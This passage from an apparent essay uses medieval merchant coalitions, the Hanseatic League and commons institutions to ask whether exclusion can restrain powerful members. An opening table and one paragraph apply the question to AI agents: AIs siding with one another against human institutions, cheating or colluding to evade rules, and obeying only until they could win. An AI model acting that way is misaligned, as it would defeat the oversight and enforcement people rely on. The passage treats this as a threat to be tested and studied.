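| **Outside option** | Poor while people have useful work to sell | Poor while AIs need secure property | A large enough stake can offset a good one | Eventually better than membership |
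| **Excluders** | The state can punish those who deal with a banned AI | AIs punish theft because they could be next | Software can take a deposit without a vote | AIs side with one another |
| **Gatekeeper** | Human courts | Courts that AIs may come to run | Marketplaces and whoever judges disputes | AIs, by force or by default |

How attractive leaving becomes for an AI depends partly on what share of its income comes from partners who would join a ban, and on what it could earn without them. Historical cases can also show whether merchants, towns and states stayed in a network when they could prosper elsewhere.

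Embargoes and expulsions leave records, which make it easier to check whether the excluders all kept to the exclusion. The most informative cases are those in which the other members badly needed the offender, because expelling a member nobody needs is easy. Experiments with people can also help, because the experimenter can set how much each player would lose by punishing another.

Written rules are weak evidence about who controlled the gatekeeper. A charter may give every member an equal vote while one of them keeps the accounts, appoints the judges or commands the only fleet. Better evidence is whether powerful members ever lost a case and then paid the judgment.

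All four positions also depend on whether AI agents respond to the threat at all. Shulman's comparison applies to an AI that weighs what it could gain against what it could lose, but an actual agent may do this badly or not at all. Researchers can test this by giving agents a profitable way to cheat, varying the penalty and the chance of detection, and checking whether the agents cheat less when either is higher. They can also let the agents communicate, to see whether the agents enforce the rules against one another or work together to evade them. But an agent that obeys when it has no prospect of winning might behave differently once it has one, so good behaviour in these tests would not answer Yudkowsky's argument.

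## Did exclusion discipline merchants who dealt as equals?

The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean are the best-known merchants said to have kept one another honest without relying on courts. They were Jewish merchants from the Muslim west, chiefly North Africa and Sicily, who shipped flax, olive oil, copper and textiles. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a long and dangerous voyage by sending his goods to another trader in Palermo, who would sell them for him. But that trader could steal the money, or report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

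Economists call this an *agency problem*, because the merchant depends on an agent he cannot watch. An honest agent could also lose money to storms, pirates or sudden price changes, so a loss did not prove cheating.

Historians know these merchants from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. The papers include hundreds of business letters, with many remarks about how other traders had behaved. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) argued that the traders relied on such information to keep agents honest. In Greif's account, they formed a *coalition*, whose members hired only one another as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. Members did not consider an agent a cheat for cheating a known cheat.

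### Why a merchant would turn away someone else's cheat

Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) explains why a merchant would not hire an agent known to have cheated others, even if the agent had never harmed him. A known cheat has to be paid more to stay honest.

In the model, a merchant pays his agent a wage W each round. The agent can gain G by cheating, but the merchant then fires him. Even an honest agent loses his job with probability t each round, for example because trade routes shift. An honest agent who is out of work finds a new job with probability h per round. If d is the discount factor, as before, and an agent earns nothing while out of work, the lowest wage that keeps him honest is

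W = G · [1 − d(1 − t) − d · t · H], where H = h / [1 − d(1 − h)]

H measures an agent's prospects when he is looking for work relative to his prospects when he has it. It is 1 if he will find a job at once and 0 if nobody will ever hire him again.

Suppose G = 100, d = 0.9, t = 0.3 and h = 0.5. An agent with a clean record then stays honest for a wage of 12.5. A known cheat needs a wage of 37, because he will never find another job once this one ends and so has less to lose by cheating again. Merchants therefore prefer to hire the agent with the clean record, even if they feel no loyalty to the victim and don't think the cheat is dishonest by nature.

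Everyone who employs an agent benefits when other merchants avoid hiring cheats. If other merchants ignored what a cheat had done, he could find work as easily as anyone else, and employers would have to pay a wage of 68.5 to keep an agent honest.

The arrangement depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they all expect the others to hire a cheat, his prospects are as good as an honest agent's, so he costs no more to employ and nobody has a reason to refuse him. The preference for honest agents also disappears if jobs never end by accident, because both kinds of agent would then need a wage of 10.

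### The ruin of Abun ben Sadaqa

In March 1055 Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote to a former associate, Hayyim ben Ammar, who had told him he was ashamed to receive Abun's letters. People were saying that Abun had taken money from "the Maghribi elder". When Abun greeted people, they answered that he owed money. One would say a hundred dinars and another five hundred, and by the time he wrote the figure had reached a thousand. Nahray ben Nissim, a leading merchant in Fustat, had stopped answering him.

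Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, sees this as community enforcement because people Abun had never harmed were shunning him. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, disagree. They argue that someone had accused Abun in a court, that the money may have had nothing to do with trade, and that Nahray is the only merchant known to have broken off contact with him. Greif replies that the "court" was a *majlis*, a word for any place where people gathered, and that the money belonged to the estate of a Sicilian trader who had died in Jerusalem.

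They also disagree about how the affair ended. Greif had written that merchants dealt with Abun again only after he compensated the victim, but Edwards and Ogilvie found no mention of compensation in the letters Greif cited. Within four years Abun was doing business with Nahray again. Greif points to another letter, in which Abun complains that nobody will go into partnership with him. He also cites the historian Jessica Goldberg, who thinks Abun cleared his name but struggled to rebuild his network.

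Gossip clearly hurt Abun badly, and it reached people he had not wronged. But he was still corresponding with important merchants, so his treatment was closer to the partial exclusion that marketplace designers now propose than to a complete ban. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg 2011) likewise concludes that the business community as a group helped to enforce good conduct, though not in the way Greif had proposed.

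### How much the courts mattered

Edwards and Ogilvie challenge much more than the Abun case. They show that Maghribi traders registered partnerships in court, had judges certify their accounts, and sued over debts. Some also went into business with Muslims, although Jewish law forbade such partnerships. If a Muslim partner had plenty of other work, a coalition could not have punished him by refusing to hire him again, so the traders must have had other ways to enforce a bargain. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed.

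Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the documents record thousands of agency relations, but fewer than six court documents might concern a dispute between a merchant and his agent. About 75% of agency relations had no legal contract. In 2012 he added that Edwards and Ogilvie's sources named at least 550 partners and agents, of whom at most ten (under 2%) were Muslims. In Genoa, a century after the Maghribi traders, outsiders sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents.

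These figures show that lawsuits against agents were rare and that the traders mostly hired agents from their own group, but not that the courts were unimportant. Edwards and Ogilvie object that people were less likely to leave papers from Muslim courts in the Geniza, because these were in Arabic script. Greif replies that many Arabic legal papers survive there anyway, and that merchants who filled their letters with business troubles would have mentioned their lawsuits. But he accepts that a feared court might hear very few cases, because people would behave well to stay out of it.

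The limits on the courts' power are better evidence. According to Greif, the Jewish court had little power to make an unwilling defendant appear, awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. One merchant formed a partnership in about 1075 and was still trying to get an account of it from his partner in 1085. Yaqub ibn Allan, a merchant in Fustat, had complained to the court several times about his agent in Tunisia. He threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about the agent's conduct unless the judges settled the matter.

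People who owed the Tunisian agent money then refused to pay him. Most Maghribi traders were vulnerable to this pressure, because 71% of those who appear repeatedly in the letters acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa. A trader who sold other people's goods usually had his own goods in someone else's hands. Those goods served as a stake, although nobody had set its size or decided who should hold it.

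Edwards and Ogilvie note that the hostility began when a power of attorney arrived from Fustat. Because a legal document set off the informal punishment, it is hard to give either the law or reputation sole credit. Greif himself says that courts helped by making misconduct public.

The two sides have moved closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, accept that some of the Maghribi traders formed "a web of trusted business associates" that helped to enforce agreements, but deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. Greif accepts that the traders used courts for many purposes. They still disagree about how much the threat of a lawsuit restrained agents and whether the Maghribis differed much from European merchants, who also relied on both reputation and law.

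### What the other merchants had to know

Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news travelled well enough for a whole community to punish a cheat. Two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Stories could also grow as people repeated them, as with the thousand dinars that Abun supposedly owed.

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) models how much people need to know to cooperate when they keep meeting new partners. It shows that they can cooperate even if each person knows only what has happened in their own dealings. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone else, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who began it. If people care enough about future dealings, the fear of starting such a collapse keeps them honest. But the punishment falls mostly on innocent people, and a single mistake can set it off.

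Kandori's better solution is to give each person a visible label, such as "good standing" or "guilty". A new partner needs to see only the label, not the history behind it. Whoever updates the labels must also know whether the mistreated partner was guilty, because a person who mistreats a guilty partner is carrying out the punishment and should keep his good standing. Greif's coalition had a similar rule for agents who cheated a cheater.

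The Maghribis had no official labels, but they could ask about a stranger. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) reconstructs their connections from about 200 translated letters. Traders within each town knew one another well, and a few large merchants linked the towns. Someone in Tunisia enquiring about a trader in Fustat could ask a member of the powerful Taherti family, who could then ask Nahray. Such enquiries would let reputation work over long distances without a formal coalition.

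Trade went worse where news did not reach. Bernstein cites Goldberg's finding that, outside the postal routes, more than half of the transactions described in the letters led to a complaint about the agent or a report of a loss. Some of these losses must have come from bad luck or misunderstanding, but a merchant without regular letters about prices could not easily tell those losses from theft, and neither could anyone he complained to.

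### Permanent exclusion or compensation

Exclusion also depends on victims reporting cheating honestly. Ali and Miller showed with Ann, Bob and Carol that permanent exclusion can give a victim a reason to keep quiet, and that a temporary ban can do better. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, identified a related weakness in Greif's model. The model explains why other merchants refuse to hire a cheat, but not why the victim fires him. If replacing an agent is costly and nobody else has seen the offence, the victim is better off keeping him. Because agents can foresee this, they all cheat.

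Harbord's remedy comes from Greif's own description of Maghribi practice, in which traders shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. The payment must at least equal the gain from cheating but be smaller than what the cheat would lose by never working again. The cheat then prefers to pay, the victim prefers to keep employing him, and cheating brings no profit.

Letting a blamed agent pay and keep working supports as much trade as Greif's version if merchants can observe their own agents perfectly. It works better when merchants sometimes blame an honest agent by mistake. Under permanent exclusion, the community would lose that agent for good, and cooperation would collapse once enough agents had bad reputations.

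A merchant who expects compensation has a reason to invent an offence, which is the opposite of the temptation Ali and Miller found. Harbord suggests that the Maghribis may have discouraged this by letting traders cheat a merchant who was himself accused of cheating. That safeguard seems rough, since the accusation against him might also be false. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right about Abun's letters, his case is no evidence that compensation ended a boycott.

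### Diamond dealers and cotton merchants

A trade association can reduce both temptations by having someone other than the victim decide what happened. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how diamond dealers in New York did this. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to let fellow dealers arbitrate their disputes. If the loser did not pay, the club could suspend or expel him, post his name, and notify diamond exchanges in other countries.

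The notice worked like one of Kandori's labels, because other dealers only had to read it and did not need to judge the original quarrel. The club otherwise kept arbitration confidential, so a dealer who lost but paid promptly could keep his good reputation.

The club's private system still relied partly on the courts, especially when a dealer planned to leave the trade. Such a dealer had little to fear from expulsion, but a New York court could confirm the arbitrators' award and make him pay.

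The American cotton industry had a similar system on a larger scale. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) found that the industry had "almost entirely opted out of the public legal system" in favour of its own rules and tribunals. As in the diamond trade, a firm that ignored a tribunal's award risked losing its membership and having its name circulated.

The cotton trade also shows why an association might reserve exclusion for those who refuse to pay. An expert can examine a shipment and decide whether it meets the contract. But, as Bernstein points out, the examination doesn't show whether the seller sent the wrong goods on purpose, or whether the buyer honestly believed they were wrong. Tribunals can order compensation without knowing either, and it is much easier to establish whether the loser then pays than whether he meant to cheat.

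Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, give a theoretical reason for leaving punishment to specialists. If specialists can punish effectively, it is best for them alone to punish an ordinary cheat, and only once. A wider boycott would reduce the future cooperation that gives specialists a reason to do their job. The community still has to discipline the specialists, at least in part. In a trade association, ordinary members would have to be ready to act against arbitrators who favour their friends.

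Even well-designed rules may eventually stop deterring cheating. Barak Richman reported in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) that breaches of trust had become common among diamond merchants and that their private system often failed to deal with them. Falling profits alone could cause such a breakdown. If membership in the first worked example were worth 8 per round instead of 10, the expected loss from cheating would fall from 27 to 18. The member would then cheat to gain 20, even with the same rules and the same chance of detection.

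### How equal the traders were

Greif described the Maghribis as a homogeneous group of middle-class traders, and they did formally deal with one another as equals. Their usual arrangement was the *suhba*, in which traders did each other unpaid favours of equal value. But Bernstein explains that these favours could take very different amounts of work. An important trader might ask a minor one to spend two weeks gathering flax, and repay him in full with a short letter of introduction.

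That letter was valuable because of the writer's *jah*, his standing and connections. In the first half of the century nobody had more of it than Ibn Awkal, a merchant in Fustat, and his agents went to great lengths to avoid displeasing him. When his nephew in Palermo lost money on some of Ibn Awkal's flax, the nephew covered the loss from his own profits, although he did not have to.

Ibn Awkal and Nahray were less careful with their agents. They were slow to answer letters and sometimes neglected business they had promised to do. The agents usually complained politely, suggested an excuse for the merchant, and made it clear that they wanted to keep working with him. A minor trader who broke with Ibn Awkal would have lost his best connection, but Ibn Awkal had many other agents.

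In the most telling incident, Ibn Awkal sent silver to another powerful family, the Tahertis in Tunisia, and asked them to forward it to Spain, where he expected a better price. They melted it down for their own use instead. The two families went on dealing with each other for the next four years. They may have settled the matter privately, but the Tahertis appear to have been exempt from exclusion.

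In the letters translated into English, Bernstein found no case of the traders punishing someone by excluding him completely. In all five cases that Greif offers as evidence of group punishment, a large or well-connected merchant either imposed the harm or was the person whose help the accused wanted. Goldberg doubts that the community even had the power to exclude a full-fledged merchant.

The surviving letters probably make the system look more effective than it was. About 85% of them went to Ibn Awkal, Nahray or other Fustat merchants who dealt directly with those two men. Their agents had the most to fear from a bad report. The letters contain much less evidence of how two minor traders treated each other, or of how often a minor trader put up with being cheated because complaining would have left him worse off.

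Such a trader's one other recourse was to go to Fustat, or send a representative, and put his claim to mediators attached to the Jewish court, some of whom were merchants. Bernstein thinks a large merchant would probably have accepted the mediators' proposal, since defying them could damage his reputation. Historians disagree about how often anyone sought this mediation.

Greif's model leaves out these inequalities because all its agents are identical. The only kind of power it can represent is a good outside option, which raises the wage an agent needs to stay honest. With the earlier numbers, an agent who could earn 20 per round elsewhere would need a wage of about 30 instead of 12.5. The model has no merchant whom the others need too much to exclude, and none who can decide which accusations spread. Ibn Awkal was both, and there is little evidence in the letters that his agents could have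 disciplined him as he disciplined them.

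## Did trading leagues restrain rulers and their own strongest towns?

Ibn Awkal was powerful because other merchants wanted his business. A medieval ruler could also send soldiers to seize a foreign merchant's goods, or stand by while a mob did it. Merchants who feared this stayed away, which cost the ruler money too. Edward I of England complained in 1283 that poor protection was keeping foreign traders out of his kingdom.

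Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994) that merchant guilds emerged in the late Middle Ages to solve this problem. They counted a society of merchants, a town government or a league of towns as a guild if it could organise a boycott of a ruler who mistreated its members. A ruler who wanted the members' trade then had to treat all of them properly.

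### Why a ruler could afford to cheat one merchant

Greif set out the model again in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. A city collects a toll on all trade and spends some of the money on protecting merchants. More merchants bring more trade until the market is full and trade has reached its efficient volume. One merchant more or less then makes almost no difference to the total, so a city that stops protecting one of them saves money at once and loses almost nothing if he never comes back.

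Suppose that x merchants bring trade worth

100 − (100 − x)² / 100

which reaches its maximum of 100 when 100 merchants come. The city takes a toll of 10% and spends 5% on protection, so it keeps 5 per round, and it values the next round at 0.9 times the current one. Abandoning one merchant saves it 0.05. If only he stays away, trade falls to 99.99, and the lost income is worth less than 0.005 in total. If two friends stay away with him, the loss is about 0.04, still less than the saving. But if all 100 stay away for good, the city loses 45, nine times what it could save by abandoning every one of them.

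In general, a complete boycott deters the city if

c ≤ d · (t − c) / (1 − d)

where t is the toll and c the cost of protection, both as shares of the value of trade. The merchants need an organisation to tell them when to boycott, because news of one man's mistreatment may reach only a few friends, and people may disagree about whether the city broke its word.

Keeping merchants away once a boycott has begun is harder. When few merchants come, each is valuable to the city, so it has good reason to treat a boycott-breaker well. In the example, if 94 or fewer merchants came, the city would do better to protect them all than to cheat any of them, even if only the cheated merchant would stay away in response. A boycott that members were free to ignore might therefore keep only six merchants at home and reduce trade by less than 0.4%. Greif and his colleagues concluded that a guild had to punish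 members who broke a boycott.

von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree. In their version, a guild needs the power to limit its membership but no internal machinery for punishing boycott-breakers. Whatever the theory requires, medieval merchants did punish them. Flemish rules of 1240 barred a man who defied the guild's decisions from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants, and fined anyone who ignored his exclusion five shillings. When German towns stopped selling grain to Norway in 1284, they stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers from their own side. Norway ran so short of food that it gave in.

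A boycott could also win a promise that the ruler did not keep. Genoa banned trade with Tabriz, in Persia, after its ruler confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. Four years later he offered compensation and better treatment, and the merchants hurried back. Many were then robbed or killed, and the merchants lost goods worth 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they refused to rely on his word.

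### The embargoes of Bruges

The best evidence for the model comes from the Hanseatic League, or Hansa. It began as groups of German merchants trading abroad and became an alliance of towns led by Lübeck, on the Baltic. Its merchants had trading posts in London, Bergen, Novgorod and Bruges, the great market of Flanders. They boycotted Bruges three times in eighty years.

In 1280 German merchants and most of the other foreigners in Bruges moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. They returned two years later, after Bruges agreed to new terms. Bruges then kept its word to the Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. Greif argues that this was because the German trading post could give orders only to merchants who were in Bruges at the time, so it could not stop those at home from coming to trade during a boycott.

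The Germans left again in 1307, this time alone. In 1309 Bruges confirmed their privileges, and it respected them for decades while trade grew.

The third embargo began in 1358, after Bruges refused to compensate the League for losses its merchants had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. Two years earlier, the League's first general assembly, or diet, had taken control of the Bruges post. The diet now threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke the embargo. Bruges tried to split its opponents by offering privileges to Kampen, a town outside the League, and Cologne, a member. Kampen accepted, but Cologne refused. Grain became scarce in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the League's demands, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*. The new privileges were so detailed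 that Bruges would have struggled to reinterpret them.

The Germans did better without allies in 1307 than they had with them in 1280, which fits Greif's theory well. He thinks they had become more disciplined in the meantime, and cites as a milestone the expulsion of Bremen, which had refused to join the embargo of Norway.

### Bremen, which had its own charter

In the usual account, which Greif follows, the German towns shut Bremen's merchants out of all their foreign trading posts, and Bremen did not rejoin until 1358. The historian Ulrich Weidinger argues in the *Bremisches Jahrbuch* (2009) that the penalty was much narrower. In 1285 the towns that had taken part in the embargo barred Bremen's citizens from trading with them, but did not take away any privileges abroad. They suspended the ban in 1293 and ended it in 1294.

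Bremen had good reasons to accept the ban. It did little business in the Baltic, where most of these towns lay, and in 1279 it had obtained its own Norwegian charter, almost identical to the one Lübeck and its allies had received a year earlier. A successful embargo would mainly have strengthened Lübeck, Bremen's chief rival in Norway. The Norwegian king also rewarded Bremen's loyalty by cutting its toll on a last of herring (a large shipping measure) from eight shillings to five in 1292, and to three in 1294.

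This was exit, in the sense used earlier. The ban also did little harm to the other towns, because Norway depended on German grain and surrendered within a year without Bremen's help.

Bremen's advantage did not last. Of 186 German merchants who shipped dried fish from Bergen to England between 1303 and 1311, eight came from Bremen and 46 from Lübeck. Weidinger believes Bremen had been trading with Norway for over 250 years when the dispute began, but *Bremen's trade with the North Atlantic, c. 1400–1700* finds little evidence of Bremen merchants there before the charter of 1279. Bremen's position in Norway may therefore have depended more on royal favour than on long experience.

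By 1358 Bremen was much weaker. The plague had killed at least half of its people, according to the podcast History of the Germans, and a feud with the count of Hoya had left many of its richest citizens in captivity. It asked the League for admission and accepted demanding terms:

- It had to send a ship with 50 armed men to defend the Sound, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, whenever Lübeck and its neighbours asked, and one with 100 men to protect the Elbe whenever Hamburg asked.
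- It had to obey the League's decisions and punish citizens who broke an embargo with loss of life and property.
- It could use its own privileges in England, Norway and Flanders only if this did not harm other Hanseatic merchants.

Breaking any of these terms would mean immediate expulsion. The third term removed much of the independence that had made exclusion bearable in 1285. The admission charter also refers to an earlier exclusion from the League's privileges, but its date and cause are uncertain. A later Bremen chronicle describes grass growing in the streets during that exclusion, though Weidinger thinks the feud caused the damage.

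If he is right about the ban of 1285, Greif's explanation for the success of 1307 loses some support. The ban had ended thirteen years before, and its target had benefited from it, so it can hardly have frightened other towns into obedience. Better evidence of growing discipline comes from 24 letters that towns from almost the whole Hanseatic region sent in 1294 and 1295. The towns all agreed that Lübeck should replace Visby, on the island of Gotland, as the court of appeal for the trading post in Novgorod.

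### Cologne, which could do without the Baltic

Cologne was harder to discipline than Bremen. History of the Germans calls it the oldest, largest and richest member of the League. Its merchants had held privileges in England since about 1130 and won complete freedom to trade there in 1194, before merchants from Lübeck arrived in any numbers. They charged the newcomers special dues until Emperor Frederick II forbade it in 1226. The two groups did not form a single association in London until 1282.

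Cologne lived mainly from the trade between the Rhine and England, so it had little to gain from a quarrel over the Baltic. In 1468 the Danes seized several English ships, and the English government held the Hanseatic League responsible. The government imprisoned the League's merchants in London but spared those from Cologne, according to The History of London's *The German Hanse in London and the Steelyard*. In 1469 the dispute became a naval war. Cologne refused to join, and Edward IV let its merchants keep trading under their old privileges.

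Cologne was also refusing to pay dues on its trade in the Low Countries, which the League's post in Bruges demanded. The duke of Burgundy, who ruled there, decided the case in Cologne's favour in 1470. That year a diet threatened Cologne with expulsion, and in 1471 the League expelled it.

At first the ban achieved little. The other towns could close their own markets and trading posts to Cologne, but they could not shut it out of London, where Cologne's merchants now had privileges that the other towns' merchants had lost. The expulsion also hurt the League's cause in England, because English cloth could still reach Germany through Cologne. This is what the member's condition predicts for a town with a good outside option.

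The League solved the problem by bargaining with King Edward. Its privateers had been attacking English ships, and Cologne could not supply the timber, wax and other goods that England had bought from the Baltic. Under the Treaty of Utrecht in 1474, Edward restored the League's privileges, promised it £10,000 in compensation and gave it the Steelyard in London. He also agreed to deny Cologne those privileges while it remained outside the League.

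Cologne rejoined the League within two years. It had to give up its separate position in London and accept the League's authority there again. The treaty was probably not the only reason, since Cologne had also spent heavily on the war against Charles the Bold, the duke of Burgundy, whose army besieged the nearby town of Neuss in 1474 and 1475. But the timing suggests that losing the English market mattered a great deal, because Cologne had held out for three years while London was open to its merchants.

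Exclusion therefore restrained the League's richest member, but only once someone outside the League agreed to enforce it. The treaty made leaving the League much worse without making membership more valuable.

Cologne's conduct in 1358 fits this explanation. When Bruges offered it privileges that year, Bruges was under embargo, was about to run short of grain, and might soon settle with the League. In 1468, Cologne was keeping a business in England that its merchants had built over more than three centuries.

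### Brunswick, which the League expelled for a revolt

The Hanseatic League expelled Brunswick in 1375 for an internal revolt, not for breaking an embargo. In 1374 the town's citizens had risen against the council and publicly executed ten councillors. Other councillors fled to Lübeck, where delegates of the Hanseatic towns were meeting, and begged for help. The University of Oldenburg's *Workshop 1* describes this as the first time the League intervened on a large scale in the affairs of a single town.

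Brunswick lived from making cloth, metal goods and weapons as well as from trade, according to the City of Braunschweig's *Hanseatic tradition*. But its merchants travelled to England, Flanders, Denmark, Russia and Gotland, and needed the League's privileges in many of those markets. The town lay far inland, and its rivers led to Bremen, which had promised in 1358 to obey the League's decisions. A king could help a port like Bremen by cutting a toll, but Brunswick had no foreign patron who could offer it a way round its neighbours.

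The other towns and their foreign posts enforced the ban. Each side's losses are hard to measure, but the League could probably replace Brunswick's goods more easily than Brunswick could replace its markets. In 1380 the town gave in. Its envoys did public penance in Lübeck, and it promised to build a chapel in atonement and let the exiles return. A full settlement took until 1386. The ban had won an apology and compensation, but it did not undo the revolt, since craftsmen kept seats on the council even after the settlement.

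The councillors who decided such cases had an interest in the outcome, since most were wealthy merchants who might one day face a revolt themselves. In 1418 a diet prescribed expulsion for any community that rose against its council. Brunswick's neighbours in Saxony wanted to go further, and in their own regional league they gave one another the right to intervene directly.

The statutes of 1418 are a clear case of capture. Merchants had accepted the threat of exclusion because it protected their goods abroad, but the ruling families now used it to keep their council seats. If a craftsman sought a say in his town's taxes, every merchant there could lose his foreign privileges. The families' best defence was that a violent change of government might endanger contracts and debts, but the penalty was the same whether the old council had governed well or badly.

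### Why nobody expelled Lübeck

The League had recently applied this principle unevenly in Lübeck's case. In 1408 Lübeck's citizens drove out much of their council, and the old families did not regain power until 1416. The League had expelled Brunswick but did not expel Lübeck, which was in effect exempt. Without Lübeck, the League would have lost its usual meeting place, its archive and the town that controlled the main land route between the Baltic and the North Sea.

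Lübeck also had great influence over the rules. History of the Germans' *Calamitous Victories open the Baltic to English merchants* explains how this worked in the fifteenth century. Lübeck's council sent out the invitations to each diet, with an agenda and proposals. The other towns discussed them at home and gave their delegates detailed instructions. If somebody suggested a different plan at the meeting, most delegates had no authority to accept it, so it had to go back to the towns. They usually adopted Lübeck's proposal.

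Few towns attended the League's diets, or assemblies. The League had more than 70 full members, but about a dozen delegates came to a typical diet, and only 35 came to the important one of 1418. In 1457 a diet condemned 30 towns for staying away. It fined them rather than expelling them, because losing 30 members would have harmed the League more than their absence from meetings did.

Most of Lübeck's proposals, such as common rules on shipping and contracts, were good for everyone. But in 1426 Lübeck and its neighbours went to war with Denmark and closed the Sound. Towns further east, including Danzig and Riga, had little quarrel with the Danes and used the strait to ship grain and timber to the west. They now had to send these bulky goods overland between Lübeck and Hamburg, at great expense. When the war ended in 1435, Lübeck and its allies won an exemption from the Danish toll on the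 Sound, but the eastern towns still had to pay it.

The eastern towns complained bitterly but could not realistically expel Lübeck. Yet Lübeck had limited control over them. The members rejected its proposals for a more tightly organised league, and Riga once confiscated all Lübeck's property in its harbour during a dispute, which remained unresolved, about who could buy grain directly from landowners.

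### Protection or profit

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject Greif's model, in which guilds benefit almost everyone by bringing security to merchants, tolls to rulers and goods to customers. They point out that most merchant guilds were local bodies whose members traded near home and had no foreign ruler to fear. Guilds also made trade more dangerous by fighting one another over privileges. A large trading centre might have half a dozen guilds, so a ruler who cheated one could usually expect the others to stay.

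In their own model, rulers supported guilds for money. A ruler who hired tax collectors had to let them keep part of the revenue, because they knew far more than he did about local trade. A guild could instead pay him a fixed sum in advance in return for the right to exclude outsiders from trading. This benefited the ruler and the guild's members but harmed customers and the excluded traders.

In his chapter, Greif replies to an older version of this argument, which treated guilds as cartels. A cartel reduces trade to raise prices, but trade often grew after foreign merchants received guarantees and the right to organise. In 1161 Genoa signed a fifteen-year agreement with the ruler of North Africa that protected Genoese merchants and cut their customs duty from 10% to 8%. Genoese trade there had never exceeded 500 lire a year, and it more than doubled to 1,057 lire. Greif thinks the small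 cut in duty cannot explain this growth, because merchants expected profits of over 26% on the goods. He also asks why powerful rulers would have encouraged foreigners to organise if guilds only took money from them.

Dessí and Ogilvie answer that a ruler might welcome a foreign guild as a counterweight to a local one that had grown too strong. The history of Bruges partly supports each side. Foreign merchants jointly boycotted the city in 1280, which Dessí and Ogilvie's argument makes seem unlikely. But Bruges then kept cheating the Germans while treating the others well, as Dessí and Ogilvie would expect.

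The two accounts also overlap more than they seem to. In Greif's view, a guild's monopoly in its home town gave members a steady profit that they would lose if they broke a boycott. This profit worked like a stake, except that customers paid for it through higher prices. If so, the privileges that Ogilvie condemns helped make the threat of exclusion effective. But Greif accepts that the League, once it had secured its members' rights, crushed its competitors whether or not they were more efficient.

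### Dutch ships and stronger states

Competitors learned to do without the League when it tried to shut them out. In 1370, after defeating Denmark, the League gained control of the herring fairs in Scania, in present-day southern Sweden, and banned English and Dutch traders from them. Merchants had traded cloth, spices, furs and grain at the fairs as well as fish, but without the English and Dutch, the trade soon shrank to little more than herring. The Dutch began to catch North Sea herring, which was less prized but cheaper, and both the English and the Dutch sailed on into the Baltic to buy grain and timber where they were produced.

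The League's members disagreed about whether to keep the Dutch out. History of the Germans reports that the Prussian towns, especially Danzig, valued the Dutch as customers, while Lübeck saw them as rivals. The excluders' condition failed here because each town that refused to sell to the Dutch gave up good business, while much of the benefit went to Lübeck. Bruges had struggled to find other grain suppliers in the 1350s, but a century later Dutch merchants could find willing sellers inside the League.

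Member towns also found ways to bypass one another. In 1446 Lübeck, Rostock and Wismar took sole control of the trading post in Bergen, and other Hanseatic towns responded by fetching dried fish directly from Iceland. Merchants from Hamburg and Bremen set up new trading posts in Iceland and Shetland. Bremen had once needed a charter from the Norwegian king to stay independent of Lübeck, but now it could avoid Bergen altogether.

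Meanwhile, kings were increasingly protecting merchants, as guilds had done. A merchant whose government could negotiate, retaliate or send warships had less need of a guild. English kings, for example, made agreements and enforced embargoes on behalf of English merchants in their disputes with the League. A large state could also survive the loss of one group of foreign traders more easily than a city that depended on its market. After Ivan III of Moscow took control of Novgorod in the 1470s, he preferred to direct trade towards his own lands, so foreign traders' threats to leave had little effect on him.

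In 1597 the League persuaded the emperor to expel England's Merchant Adventurers, a company of cloth exporters, from German territory. Elizabeth I closed the Steelyard the following year, and in 1611 Hamburg gave the English company a permanent base.

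## Did shared-resource institutions restrain their largest users?

A trading league could close its markets to an expelled town, putting the goods there out of the town's reach. Villages that share a pasture are in a weaker position, because a farmer who has lost the right to graze there can still bring his cows, and any grass they eat is gone for everyone else.

Economists call pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals *common-pool resources* when it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is lost to the others. A *commons institution* is a set of rules about who may use such a resource, how much each user may take and who does the maintenance. Expelling a member is not enough if nobody guards the resource, because poaching improves the outside option. Suppose the member in the first worked example could earn 4 per round after exclusion and poach another 3. Its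 expected loss from cheating would fall from 27 to 13.5, and it would cheat to gain 20. (States have the same difficulty with whales and the ozone layer.)

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes institutions in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that the users of a shared resource had run themselves for at least a century, and in one case for more than 1,000 years. Ostrom used these examples to answer the many scholars who, until the 1980s, assumed that users could not organise themselves to look after a shared resource and recommended private or government ownership instead.

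### Counting cows in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Families own their fields and gardens privately but share the forests and the high summer pasture. In 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate the shared land. Buying a farm in Törbel did not give an outsider any right to the summer pasture, and the members decided whether to admit him.

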